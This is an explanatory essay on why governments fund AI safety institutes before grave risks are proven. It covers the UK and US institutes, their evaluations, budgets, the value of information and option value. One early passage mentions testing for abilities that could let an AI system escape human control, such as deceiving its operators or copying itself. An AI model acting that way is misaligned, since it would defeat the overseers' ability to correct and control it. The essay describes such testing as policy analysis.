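# Funding AI safety institutes for what governments would learn, before the risks are proven

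## What AI safety institutes are and why their funding needed a justification

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies advanced AI systems, mainly by testing them, and reports its findings to ministers, officials and sometimes the public. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, the same week the United States announced its own. These institutes focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Governments committed money to them while specialists still disagreed about whether the gravest risks were real. One recurring defence of the spending, the capacity argument, is that governments should fund AI measurement and expertise now, whether or not anyone has shown that those risks exist.

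### What an institute does

The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing information among companies, governments, researchers and the public.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The institute's early plans were to test whether a system could help someone commit cybercrime or make a weapon, how it affected society (through bias or manipulation, for example), and how well its safeguards held up against people trying to break them. It also planned to test for abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

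*Our First Year*, a 2024 review by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes several kinds of test. In automated benchmarks, software puts hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model themselves. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials. People such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with AI's help, and researchers measure how much it improves their results. An uplift study is more useful to a security official than a list of questions, because a model may hold dangerous knowledge that a novice cannot use.

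The government gave the institute a research function partly because it expected tests to fall short. Evaluators can underestimate a system, and ministers wanted the institute to study that problem, as well as ways of making AI safer that companies were neglecting. The institute also has an information function because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies tell one another, and in 2023 they had few clear channels for telling the government anything. The institute could act as an intermediary, though sharing would be voluntary.

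Ministers also said the institute would not be a regulator, decide what the regulations should be, take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model, or declare any system "safe". A year later, Ilott and Leung likewise wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) draws a useful comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute also runs tests and publishes some of the results, but it cannot prescribe anything. In both countries, the institutes began by relying on companies to give them access.

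A test by an institute with no powers cannot by itself stop an attack or withdraw a product. It reduces harm only if a minister, a regulator or a company acts differently because of the result. A government that funds such an institute therefore has to explain why knowing more is worth the money.

### The founding and the money

The UK government announced the money before its AI safety institute existed, and justified it mainly on economic grounds. In April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, broadly trained models that underlie systems like ChatGPT. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and better public services, and cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure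 and on procurement for public services. Safety was part of the case mostly because businesses and the public would adopt systems they trusted.

Over the following months, the group's emphasis moved toward evaluating risk. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers explained in a written statement that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). On 2 November, as an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park closed, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The institute kept the research and testing, while civil servants in the parent department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities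 generally.

The government's later commitment is a better guide than the initial £100 million to what Britain decided to pay for knowledge about grave risk. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, now reports funding of £66 million per financial year.

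The American institute began smaller than the British one. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates its announcement to 1 November 2023, the day before the British launch. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), it would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It would help develop standards for testing AI models and give researchers places to run tests.

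The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to the trade publication FedScoop. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and set out a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, though FedScoop quotes its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, as saying he believes the centre will need closer to $100 million. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

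In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) summarises, told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most writing about it uses the older acronym, CAISI.

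### Two ways to justify public money

A health ministry that wants to fund a new programme usually has to show that a disease does harm and that the programme reduces it. In the 1990s, for example, researchers in Ghana, Kenya and other African countries gave insecticide-treated bed nets to randomly chosen communities and compared deaths among young children there with deaths in communities without the nets. Fewer children died in the communities that received nets. From these trials, a minister can learn that malaria kills, that nets prevent some of the deaths, and roughly how many deaths a given sum will prevent.

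Governments also pay for things that do not directly prevent harm. Suppose a town council is considering a flood wall but does not know whether the river is likely to reach the houses, and an engineer offers to survey the river for a fee. The survey will not keep water out, but it may be worth buying because it could stop the council from building a wall the town does not need or failing to build one it does.

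Economists call the worth of the survey its value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out because the council learned something first. This value depends on what the council would do with the result. If it has already decided to build the wall whatever the engineer finds, even an accurate survey is worth nothing to that decision. The same is true if the council has no money for a wall and could not act on bad news.

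The value of an engineer's survey also depends on the council's prior probability of a flood, which is how likely the councillors think a flood is before they get new information. If they are certain the river will never flood, a survey is useless to them because no result would change their minds. They stand to gain a good deal from one if they think a flood is quite possible and are torn about the wall.

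The two kinds of justification therefore require different evidence. Bed nets are justified by proof of harm and proof that the nets work. A council can justify a flood survey before anyone has proved that a flood is coming, but it needs some reason to take the possibility seriously, a realistic chance that the findings will change what it does, and a fee that is small compared with the losses from a wrong decision. Supporters of the capacity argument think funding for AI safety institutes should be justified in the same way as the survey.

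### What was known in late 2023

When ministers founded the UK institute, they could not justify it with proven results, as one can for bed nets, because the existence of some grave AI risks was still disputed. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to the government's paper on the institute that some risks already harmed people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". She answered doubters by citing the mathematician I.J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The paper's introduction states more firmly that advanced AI systems "pose significant risks".

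The two passages are compatible, since a danger can be significant because of its size even when people dispute that it exists. But "significant" covers claims with very different support. The introduction's examples are worded more tentatively as the harms get worse. Chatbots had already encouraged harmful actions. AI "could" help someone conduct a sophisticated cyberattack or develop a chemical weapon. The government reported only that some experts were concerned about the worst outcome, a permanent loss of human control. Its press release for the launch called this the "most unlikely but extreme risk".

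Most of the support for the graver claims was the judgement of informed people. The governments at Bletchley Park agreed that powerful AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Ilott and Leung also cite a warning from the UK's cyber agency that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Neither statement is a measurement, but both deserve some weight because they come from officials with access to specialists and, in the second case, to intelligence.

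Companies held most of the measurements that did exist. The UK government observed in the founding paper for its institute that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that the leading AI companies did most of this testing internally, and that no outsider could verify the results. A minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen had to rely on the developer's answer or go without one.

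That shaped how ministers justified the funding. They described the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances, and its work as a move from speculative discussion towards empirical research. Because the institute was meant to produce evidence about the risks, they did not treat that evidence as a condition of funding it. Ilott and Leung made the same point more bluntly: if people worry that models might assist cyberattacks or resist human control, "let's measure that risk".

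It makes sense to fund a test before its result is known, because a rule against doing so would prevent most research. But that alone doesn't justify funding AI safety institutes. People dispute the existence of many dangers, and no government builds an institute for each of them. Someone who defends AI safety institutes has to give a reason for spending the money on AI other than the dispute itself.

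### The evidence dilemma

At Bletchley Park, the participating countries commissioned a review of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the UK institute providing the secretariat. The resulting International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025, called the difficulty that ministers had faced the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers may have to decide what to do before the evidence is strong. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for firm proof, the harm may arrive before they have prepared for it, and some responses may no longer be possible.

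The dilemma is sharpest for measures that are costly and hard to undo, such as a law that bars companies from releasing models without a license. An institute that tests models without binding anyone looks like a way to avoid both mistakes, because it costs far less than a mistaken law and produces knowledge that ministers lack. How far it succeeds depends on whether that knowledge arrives in time and whether anyone acts on it.

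The council by the river faces the same problem if it cannot afford a wall this year. It can still ban building on the land where the wall would go. The town gives up the houses that could have stood there, but the council can decide about the wall later, when it knows more. Option value is the value of being able to choose later instead of committing now. It is separate from the value of the survey, which is that the council learns which choice is better.

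A government cannot build expertise on the day of an emergency. The UK government said at the launch that the Taskforce had spent four months building its first team for evaluating frontier models, even with £100 million announced and the Prime Minister's backing. A government that starts recruiting only after a dangerous model appears will spend the first months of the crisis hiring.

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to do what it decides to do. For AI, this means having the staff, tools and access to understand the technology. A law requiring every model to be tested for biological-weapons capability before sale would achieve little if no official knew how to design the test or had a secure place to run it. Companies cannot fill the whole gap, because some of these tests draw on secrets that only governments hold. In arguing for a larger CAISI,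 the American think tank IFP says that being ready for surprises in AI "requires state capacity" and that the centre's budget is too small to supply enough of it.

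## The case for paying for information first

The capacity argument is older than the institutes. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own means of measuring AI systems and keep using them. Although Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic, their paper is almost entirely about ordinary government business, such as enforcing rules and awarding research grants. It therefore helps show how strong the argument is without appealing to catastrophe.

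### Why governments should measure AI

Whittlestone and Clark began with cases in which governments had learned about a technology late. Companies such as Clearview AI had already spread facial recognition, fake videos of real people had become easier to make, and, in their account, recommendation systems on sites such as YouTube had helped to radicalise people. Officials then had to respond to products they had never studied, in markets with few rules. They usually caught up by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered slow and haphazard. The two accepted that a panel may be the best source when people know very little about a subject, but thought officials needed a steady flow of data to notice which subjects deserved a panel.

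Much of that data was public. Researchers published their results and scored their systems on shared tests, so a government could have followed progress in fake video or image recognition for years before the products became common. Companies knew their own products better than officials did, but governments had also failed to collect the public data.

The two authors compared this with the way governments treat inflation. A finance ministry uses price statistics to manage the economy, and planners use traffic counts to decide where to build roads. Nobody has to prove that prices are about to run out of control before the government pays statisticians to track them, because officials use the figure whichever way it moves. The comparison is weaker when it comes to acting on the information. Central banks have long experience of raising interest rates when inflation rises, but governments in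 2021 had few equivalent ways of acting on a worrying number about AI.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement so that officials can see change. They illustrated the difference with facial recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. Each study was a measurement at one point in time. A government that reran such tests on every new version would be monitoring, and it would learn more, because companies keep updating their systems and old results may no longer hold.

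Monitoring also lets officials compare trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than AI for defending them, a government could move money towards defence before the attacks arrived.

Gender Shades is also the paper's best evidence that measurement can change what companies do without a new law. IBM updated its system in response to the findings. The researchers had built on a dataset and a method that NIST developed earlier, so public spending on measurement had helped a project run by outsiders. But this is one case, and a favourable one, because the fault was embarrassing, easy to explain and within the company's power to fix.

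### What officials would do with the data

Whittlestone and Clark listed six uses for the information, most of which would be useful even if AI never caused a disaster. Officials could check whether products complied with the law. They could publish rankings, as the American Energy Star programme does for the energy efficiency of appliances, so that buyers knew which systems were fairest and companies competed to improve. They could also develop common methods for assessing a system's effects, compare their country's AI industry with others, and decide which research to fund.

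In the research-funding example, an official would count the papers a field produces and track how quickly its systems improve on standard tests. A field that is improving quickly with few researchers may be a good place to put more money. One with many papers and little improvement may need money aimed at whatever is holding it back.

The remaining use is early warning. Companies train language models with large amounts of computing power, and using more generally produces more capable models. A government that knew where companies were using the most computing power would have some idea of who was about to build a powerful system.

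Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central part of this work themselves, because in-house staff would be closer to policymakers and could reuse their tools for new questions. They expected these staff to advise other departments as well. In their conclusion, they suggested that the staff's expertise might be worth more than the data.

They also saw that the plan could fail if a government funded a "measurement body" that had no connection to decision-makers and produced information nobody needed. To avoid this, they advised starting with small pilot projects, each for a department with a specific problem. In the cheapest version, governments would give more money to teams in existing agencies that already did similar work.

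They wrote that governments would analyse what was commercially available, as an ordinary customer could, and would not seek companies' internal intellectual property. They allowed some exceptions for national security, where monitoring might draw on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry.

They ended with three predictions of what would follow if governments built nothing:

- Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release technology whose costs fell on other people, and governments would have no tools to respond.
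- The gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen, new products would catch policymakers by surprise, and they would make hurried and imprecise laws.
- Other interests, most likely companies, would pay for measurement that served commercial ends.

By late 2023 parts of this had come true in Britain. In her foreword to the UK institute's founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and acknowledged that rapid progress had taken people by surprise. The UK government also reported that companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, which is close to the private measurement that Whittlestone and Clark had expected. Ministers responded to the surprise by founding an institute to gather information, and did not rush into a bad law. In May 2024 the institute's chair wrote that the country had still introduced no new legislation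 on AI.

### The British version

The UK government made a similar case, but for an institute that would concentrate on frontier AI. Whittlestone and Clark wanted to track AI across the economy, from hospital diagnosis to warehouse robots.

Sunak (2023) set out the reasoning in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society a week before the institute opened. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, which were competing to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would build its own ability to evaluate models.

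Whittlestone and Clark had expected better information to help governments regulate faster, and sometimes with gentler measures. Sunak cited the need for information as a reason to delay regulating. The capacity argument appeals to people who disagree about regulation partly because it leaves that question open. Supporters of strict rules can see the institute as preparation for them, while opponents can see it as an alternative.

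In the founding paper, ministers gave two reasons for the mission of minimising surprise. They argued that governments could test systems free of commercial pressure, and that governments needed to understand the technology better to make effective policy.

They also claimed that only governments could run some of the tests. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an examiner has to know the right answer, and some of that knowledge is secret. This is a strong reason for officials to take part in such tests, but a weaker one for creating a new institute, since defence and intelligence agencies already hold the secrets and ministers planned to draw on those agencies' expertise. In the United States, NIST now describes its centre's job as leading the unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

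The British institute also needed much closer access to companies than Whittlestone and Clark had proposed. Leading companies had promised the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and ministers wanted the institute to have the same access so that its researchers could test those systems without hindrance.

The two plans rested on different views of how predictable AI is. Whittlestone and Clark thought future products would grow out of research already under way. If so, public papers and products on sale would give a government much of the warning it needs. Ministers described progress as rapid and unpredictable, in which case the government would have to test each new model, preferably before release, and could do that only with the developer's permission. The institute might get better information than an ordinary customer could, but companies could withhold it.

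In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, opened his account in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) with the heading "First, we built state capacity". He wrote that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023, and that the institute now had more than 30 technical researchers. He described it as a startup inside the government, whose core work was building the capacity to assess risks empirically "so that policymakers are informed".

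Hogarth's figures show that a government can hire specialists quickly when ministers want it to, which many people might have doubted. He listed researchers, advisers, partnerships and a new office, and called these the outward signs of progress. They are evidence that the institute acquired the means to learn, but little evidence that policymakers made better decisions, so they are only the beginning of the case for funding it.

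Hogarth also argued for having those people in place early. Developers were starting to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. He wrote that large improvements could leave the institute uncertain what AI would be able to do by the end of the following year. He thought technical experts at the centre of government might be especially valuable in that case, because agents could help criminals commit crimes as well as give them information.

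### The American versions

The US institute's leaders gave more weight to commerce. In June 2024 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented plans that included a new government capability to test models directly, in slides that NIST (2024) published. Her argument for this was that safety would make people trust AI, trust would make them willing to adopt it, and adoption would speed up innovation. When the Commerce Department released the institute's strategy that year, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said: "Safety fosters innovation".

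This version assumes only that customers hesitate to use a product they do not trust, and it does not depend on a catastrophe. But an honest evaluation can lower trust by finding that a product is worse than its buyers believed, and they may then use it less. That finding would be useful to the public, but it would not help adoption in the way Kelly's reasoning requires.

The Trump administration replaced the institute's leadership and name but kept much of the argument. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) promised to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape" and celebrated the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. It also included a plan to build an "AI evaluations ecosystem". Officials would fund the science of measurement, convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods, and publish guidance so that each federal agency could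 test AI for its own work. Over time, regulators would explore using evaluations to apply existing law to AI.

The White House justified this section by the need to know how well AI systems perform and how reliable they are, without mentioning weapons, large attacks or loss of control. An agency that buys software to process benefit claims wants to know how often it makes mistakes, even if the software is otherwise safe. Elsewhere in the plan, officials wrote that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI in defence or wherever lives are at stake. A government that doesn't understand AI therefore buys badly or cannot use a tool it wants.

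Twelve pages later the White House gave a different reason. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, including from cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It told CAISI to test for these risks with the companies, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that government could keep doing this work. It added that American models were ahead, so foreign adversaries would likely soon have models with the same dangers. By that reasoning, testing a domestic model would be useful even if its developer never released it.

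Charlie Bullock read the passage as a statement about danger. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he welcomed it because it correctly recognised that such risks were possible.

In May 2026 CAISI made this case again when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. CAISI added that the agreements would give the government a clear understanding of AI's capabilities and of international competition. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not released.

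### The argument set out step by step

No single author states the whole capacity argument, but its supporters' reasons fit together as follows. The brackets mark where each step mentions risk.

1. Governments will have to make many decisions about AI, including what to buy, which research to fund, how to apply existing law and what to prepare for. (No mention of risk.)
2. They lack the detailed and timely information they need to decide well, and companies hold much of it. (No mention of risk.)
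3. Officials cannot simply rely on companies' own tests, because companies compete with one another and outsiders cannot check the results. (No mention of grave risk, though it assumes that a company's mistake could matter to other people.)
4. Some tests need secret knowledge, so only governments can run them. (Mentions risk, since these are tests of whether AI could help with weapons or attacks.)
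5. A government cannot assemble the staff and tools on the day it needs them. (No mention of risk.)
6. Better information would improve the government's decisions by enough to repay its cost. (No mention of risk, but the amount depends on what a bad decision would cost.)

Therefore governments should fund AI measurement and expertise now, whether or not anyone has shown that AI poses a grave risk.

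Without the step about secret knowledge, the argument still works, but it supports a different institution. A government that only wanted to buy software sensibly, fund good research and enforce existing law would need something like Whittlestone and Clark's monitoring teams, which it could put in a standards agency or a statistics office. It would not obviously need pathogen specialists or permission to test models before release.

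The argument depends more than it appears to on the claim that better information would repay its cost. Savings on procurement might be enough to justify a modest programme. The UK institute's £66 million a year is harder to justify that way, because much of its work is looking for dangerous abilities in frontier models, and that information has little use unless officials think the dangers are possible. A supporter therefore still needs risk to justify the price, even if the argument never mentions it.

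### Knowledge, staff and influence

Supporters of the institutes usually cite three benefits for governments: knowledge of what particular models can do, a staff of experts whom officials can consult on any question about AI, and influence over developers and the technical standards that other countries adopt. The same budget usually funds all three, but they depend on different things.

Knowledge of a model goes out of date when the developer releases a better one, so an institute has to keep testing. Its experts can be useful even when no test has found anything, because they can explain a company's claims to a minister or advise a department that is buying software. They can also leave or move to other jobs in government. On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer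 three senior officials from the centre. The centre would lose their expertise, but the government would keep it, and the officials might be closer to the decisions.

The influence a government gains from an institute depends little on whether AI is dangerous. Whittlestone and Clark thought a government with good data could shape what companies chose to measure and improve. Ministers also had national advantage in mind. When the UK launched its institute, the government advertised a deeper national "stake and influence" in the technology, and Sunak promised that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. NIST now says its centre will guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

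A country could want influence over AI standards even if AI were no more dangerous than a new kind of battery. But one country's influence partly reduces another's, since American and British officials cannot both dominate the standards. National influence may be a good reason for a particular government to fund an institute, but it does little to show that the world as a whole is better off.

Offering the three benefits together also makes the institutes harder to criticise. If someone complains that test results have not changed any decision, supporters may reply that the staff are valuable. If someone then points out that staff are leaving, supporters may reply that the country still has influence over standards. Both replies may be true, but to judge whether the money was well spent, a government would have to say beforehand which benefit it was buying and how it would recognise failure.

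### How often risk drops out of the argument

Official statements rarely make this argument without also citing risks. The White House's section on evaluations comes closest to doing so, but the same document warns about national security. The UK founding paper asserted significant risks in its introduction, and Hogarth described the institute's goal as measuring risks at the frontier.

Sunak was the most candid about combining the two. He said that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI and that people need not lose sleep over it, but he argued that, "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a responsibility to act. This argument from risk requires some chance of harm, but not proof that the harm will happen.

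Whittlestone and Clark's case also depended on harm, though of a more familiar kind. Biased facial recognition and fake videos already existed when they wrote, so they did not have to persuade anyone that a future danger was real. This helps make their case convincing, but it also limits how far their argument applies to an institute that looks for dangers nobody has yet seen.

People worried about catastrophe ask for much more than voluntary testing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that governments collect information so they know when to impose restraints. Its proposals include mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with legal protection for employees who raise concerns. Voluntary testing agreements can satisfy someone who only wants officials to be better informed, but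 not someone who thinks a company might secretly train a catastrophically dangerous model, because that company could decline to take part.

The phrase "whether or not grave risk has been shown" covers two claims. The weaker claim is that governments may pay to investigate a danger before anyone has proved it, and British ministers relied on this claim. The stronger claim is that the money would be well spent even if the danger turned out not to exist. Whittlestone and Clark give good reasons to believe the stronger claim about cheap, general monitoring of AI. For an institute that mainly tests frontier models for catastrophic abilities, the official texts support only the weaker claim.

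## The case for keeping regulatory choices open

Some defenders of public spending on AI expertise think a government can escape the evidence dilemma by putting off strict laws and using the time to prepare.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) is the fullest statement of this view. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock is a research fellow. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". "Optionality" means having good choices available later, and "radical" refers to how much they would spend on it.

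### Preparing to regulate without regulating

Winter and Bullock argue against two alternatives, one of which is leaving AI to the market. They say that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely, and that AI might become comparably important to the military. If it did, governments would step in whatever their ideology, and unprepared officials would write harsh or clumsy rules. On this reasoning, AI companies also benefit from competent regulators.

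The other alternative is to write strict rules now. Winter and Bullock object that governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. California's legislature nearly made a similar mistake in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Months later the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base version. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it shows how quickly a number in a law can go out of date. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions, because a legislature has to pass a new bill to change one.

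Their main proposals are:

- **Reporting.** Developers would have to tell the government about their safety tests and security. The Biden administration proposed a rule like this, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have obliged about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law would protect employees who report serious dangers to a government office, even if their employer had broken no law.
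- **Evaluations.** Congress would write CAISI into law, widen its mandate and give it more money. Governments would also subsidise independent testers.
- **Hiring ahead of need.** Agencies would recruit more experts than current rules require. A "reserve corps" of specialists in private jobs could advise the government in an emergency.
- **Security.** Officials would write voluntary standards to help companies protect their models from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
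- **State laws.** Congress would not block states from regulating AI until it had decided on a national approach.

In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed what a better-funded American institute would do. Its work would include evaluations, technical standards and cybersecurity requirements for companies that sell to the government.

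Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They accept that a president might need to act quickly against a dangerous model, but they worry that a president could use the same powers against opponents. They cite a contract dispute in which they think the Department of War appeared to be punishing the AI developer Anthropic for its negotiating position. Most of their measures therefore do more to inform officials than to expand their power to give companies orders.

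### The assumption they do not defend

Winter and Bullock base their case on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. They define this as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. People are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, and how society should respond.
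3. A technology that important, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) states that justifying its assumption about transformative AI is "beyond the scope of this paper". LawAI repeated the disclaimer when it announced the essay. Three months later, in a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) asked readers to assume less. He addressed anyone who saw "even a small chance" of such systems within roughly 15 years, and told readers who were certain that the predictions were hype that he would not try to change their minds.

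Authors can reasonably leave a large dispute to others, but doing so makes this defence of capacity depend on a belief about the technology. The belief is weaker than a belief in catastrophe, since someone could accept all four assumptions while expecting AI to be mostly beneficial, provided they thought it would be important and hard to predict. Many sceptics still reject it, and the defence gives those who expect AI to matter about as much as spreadsheets no reason to fund that capacity.

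Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would mostly be redundant if progress levelled off and it became clear that transformative systems were not coming. Their programme therefore falls short of a no-regret policy, meaning one that helps, or at least does no harm, whichever view of the future proves right. The harm would be small, mainly wasted public money. Whittlestone and Clark's cheaper, more general monitoring comes closer.

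### Where option value comes from

Economists worked out the reasoning behind this strategy half a century earlier, while studying land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* in 1974, the same year Claude Henry reached a similar result. They studied irreversible choices, such as flooding a valley or clearing an ancient forest, made before people know what the land will be worth.

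Suppose a government must decide whether to let farmers clear a forest. In this invented example, farming would be worth £30 million this decade and £100 million afterwards. The standing forest is worth £10 million this decade. Afterwards, there is an equal chance that it will be worth £180 million, because scientists find valuable species there, or £10 million, because they do not.

A planner who must make a permanent decision today clears the forest. Clearing it yields 30 + 100 = 130, while keeping it forever yields 10 plus the average of 180 and 10, which is 105.

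Now suppose the planner can wait until the scientists report. If they find valuable species, the planner keeps the forest and gets 180. If they do not, the planner clears it and gets 100. The average is 140, and the 10 from this decade brings the total to 150. Waiting is better than clearing now, even though the forest has the lower expected value.

In 1997 Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the 1974 result in general form. If F is what farming will be worth in the later period and S what the standing forest will be worth, then

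option value = E[max(F, S)] − max(E[F], E[S])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The left-hand term is what the planner expects if they learn first and choose afterwards, which is 140 in the example. The right-hand term is what they expect from the better choice made in ignorance, which is 100. The difference is 40. It can never be negative, because a planner who has learned something can always ignore it. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from another idea about people's dislike of risk.

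In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that can build a factory now, or wait until next year when it will know the price of its product, holds something like a call option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. If the firm builds now, it gives up that option. Dixit and Pindyck count the loss as part of the cost of building, so a factory that looks profitable may still be worth delaying. Economists call this approach real options.

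Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that the two approaches measure different things, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. The 40 in the forest example is what learning is worth to a planner who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the 20 by which waiting (150) beats the best choice available today (130). Whether to wait depends only on this second measure. If farming this decade were worth 60 instead of 30, clearing the forest now would yield 160, so the planner should clear it, even though learning would still be worth 40 to anyone who waited.

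The most useful result for AI policy came from Jon Conrad. *Information, Option, and Existence Value* (Conrad 1979) related option value to the more fundamental expected value of perfect information, and Conrad published the argument in a leading journal as *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980). Being able to choose later is worth more than choosing now because the chooser may know more by then. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi 1985) explained that option value equaled the expected value of perfect information in Conrad's numerical example because Conrad had assumed that leaving the land alone was best with or without learning. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) described option value as distinct from the value of information in the whole decision, but bounded by it. In the forest example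 the two are 40 and 20.

Graham-Tomasi observed that the prospect of learning has no value if nothing learned could show that clearing a forest was a mistake. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit manual, applies the same point to delaying a decision.

Supporters of AI safety institutes therefore cannot add option value to the value of information as a separate benefit. Keeping regulatory choices open is valuable mostly because officials expect to learn something that could change their choice. This is also why Winter and Bullock need both halves of their strategy. In the forest example, the scientists report their findings regardless of what the government does. With AI, a government that merely waited might learn about a danger only when people were hurt, so officials fund an institute to learn sooner.

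The effect of option value may also be modest. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Few such studies exist. If AI is similar, estimates of how much harm is at stake will do more to settle the argument than refinements about when to act.

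### Permanent harm and permanent law

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning led them to favour restricting an activity that might do irreversible damage. Winter and Bullock use much the same reasoning to argue for delaying restrictions. Either conclusion can be right, depending on whether the damage or the restrictions would be harder to undo.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". If the government makes a power company install equipment to clean its smoke, the company cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait until the government is more certain. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to act early.

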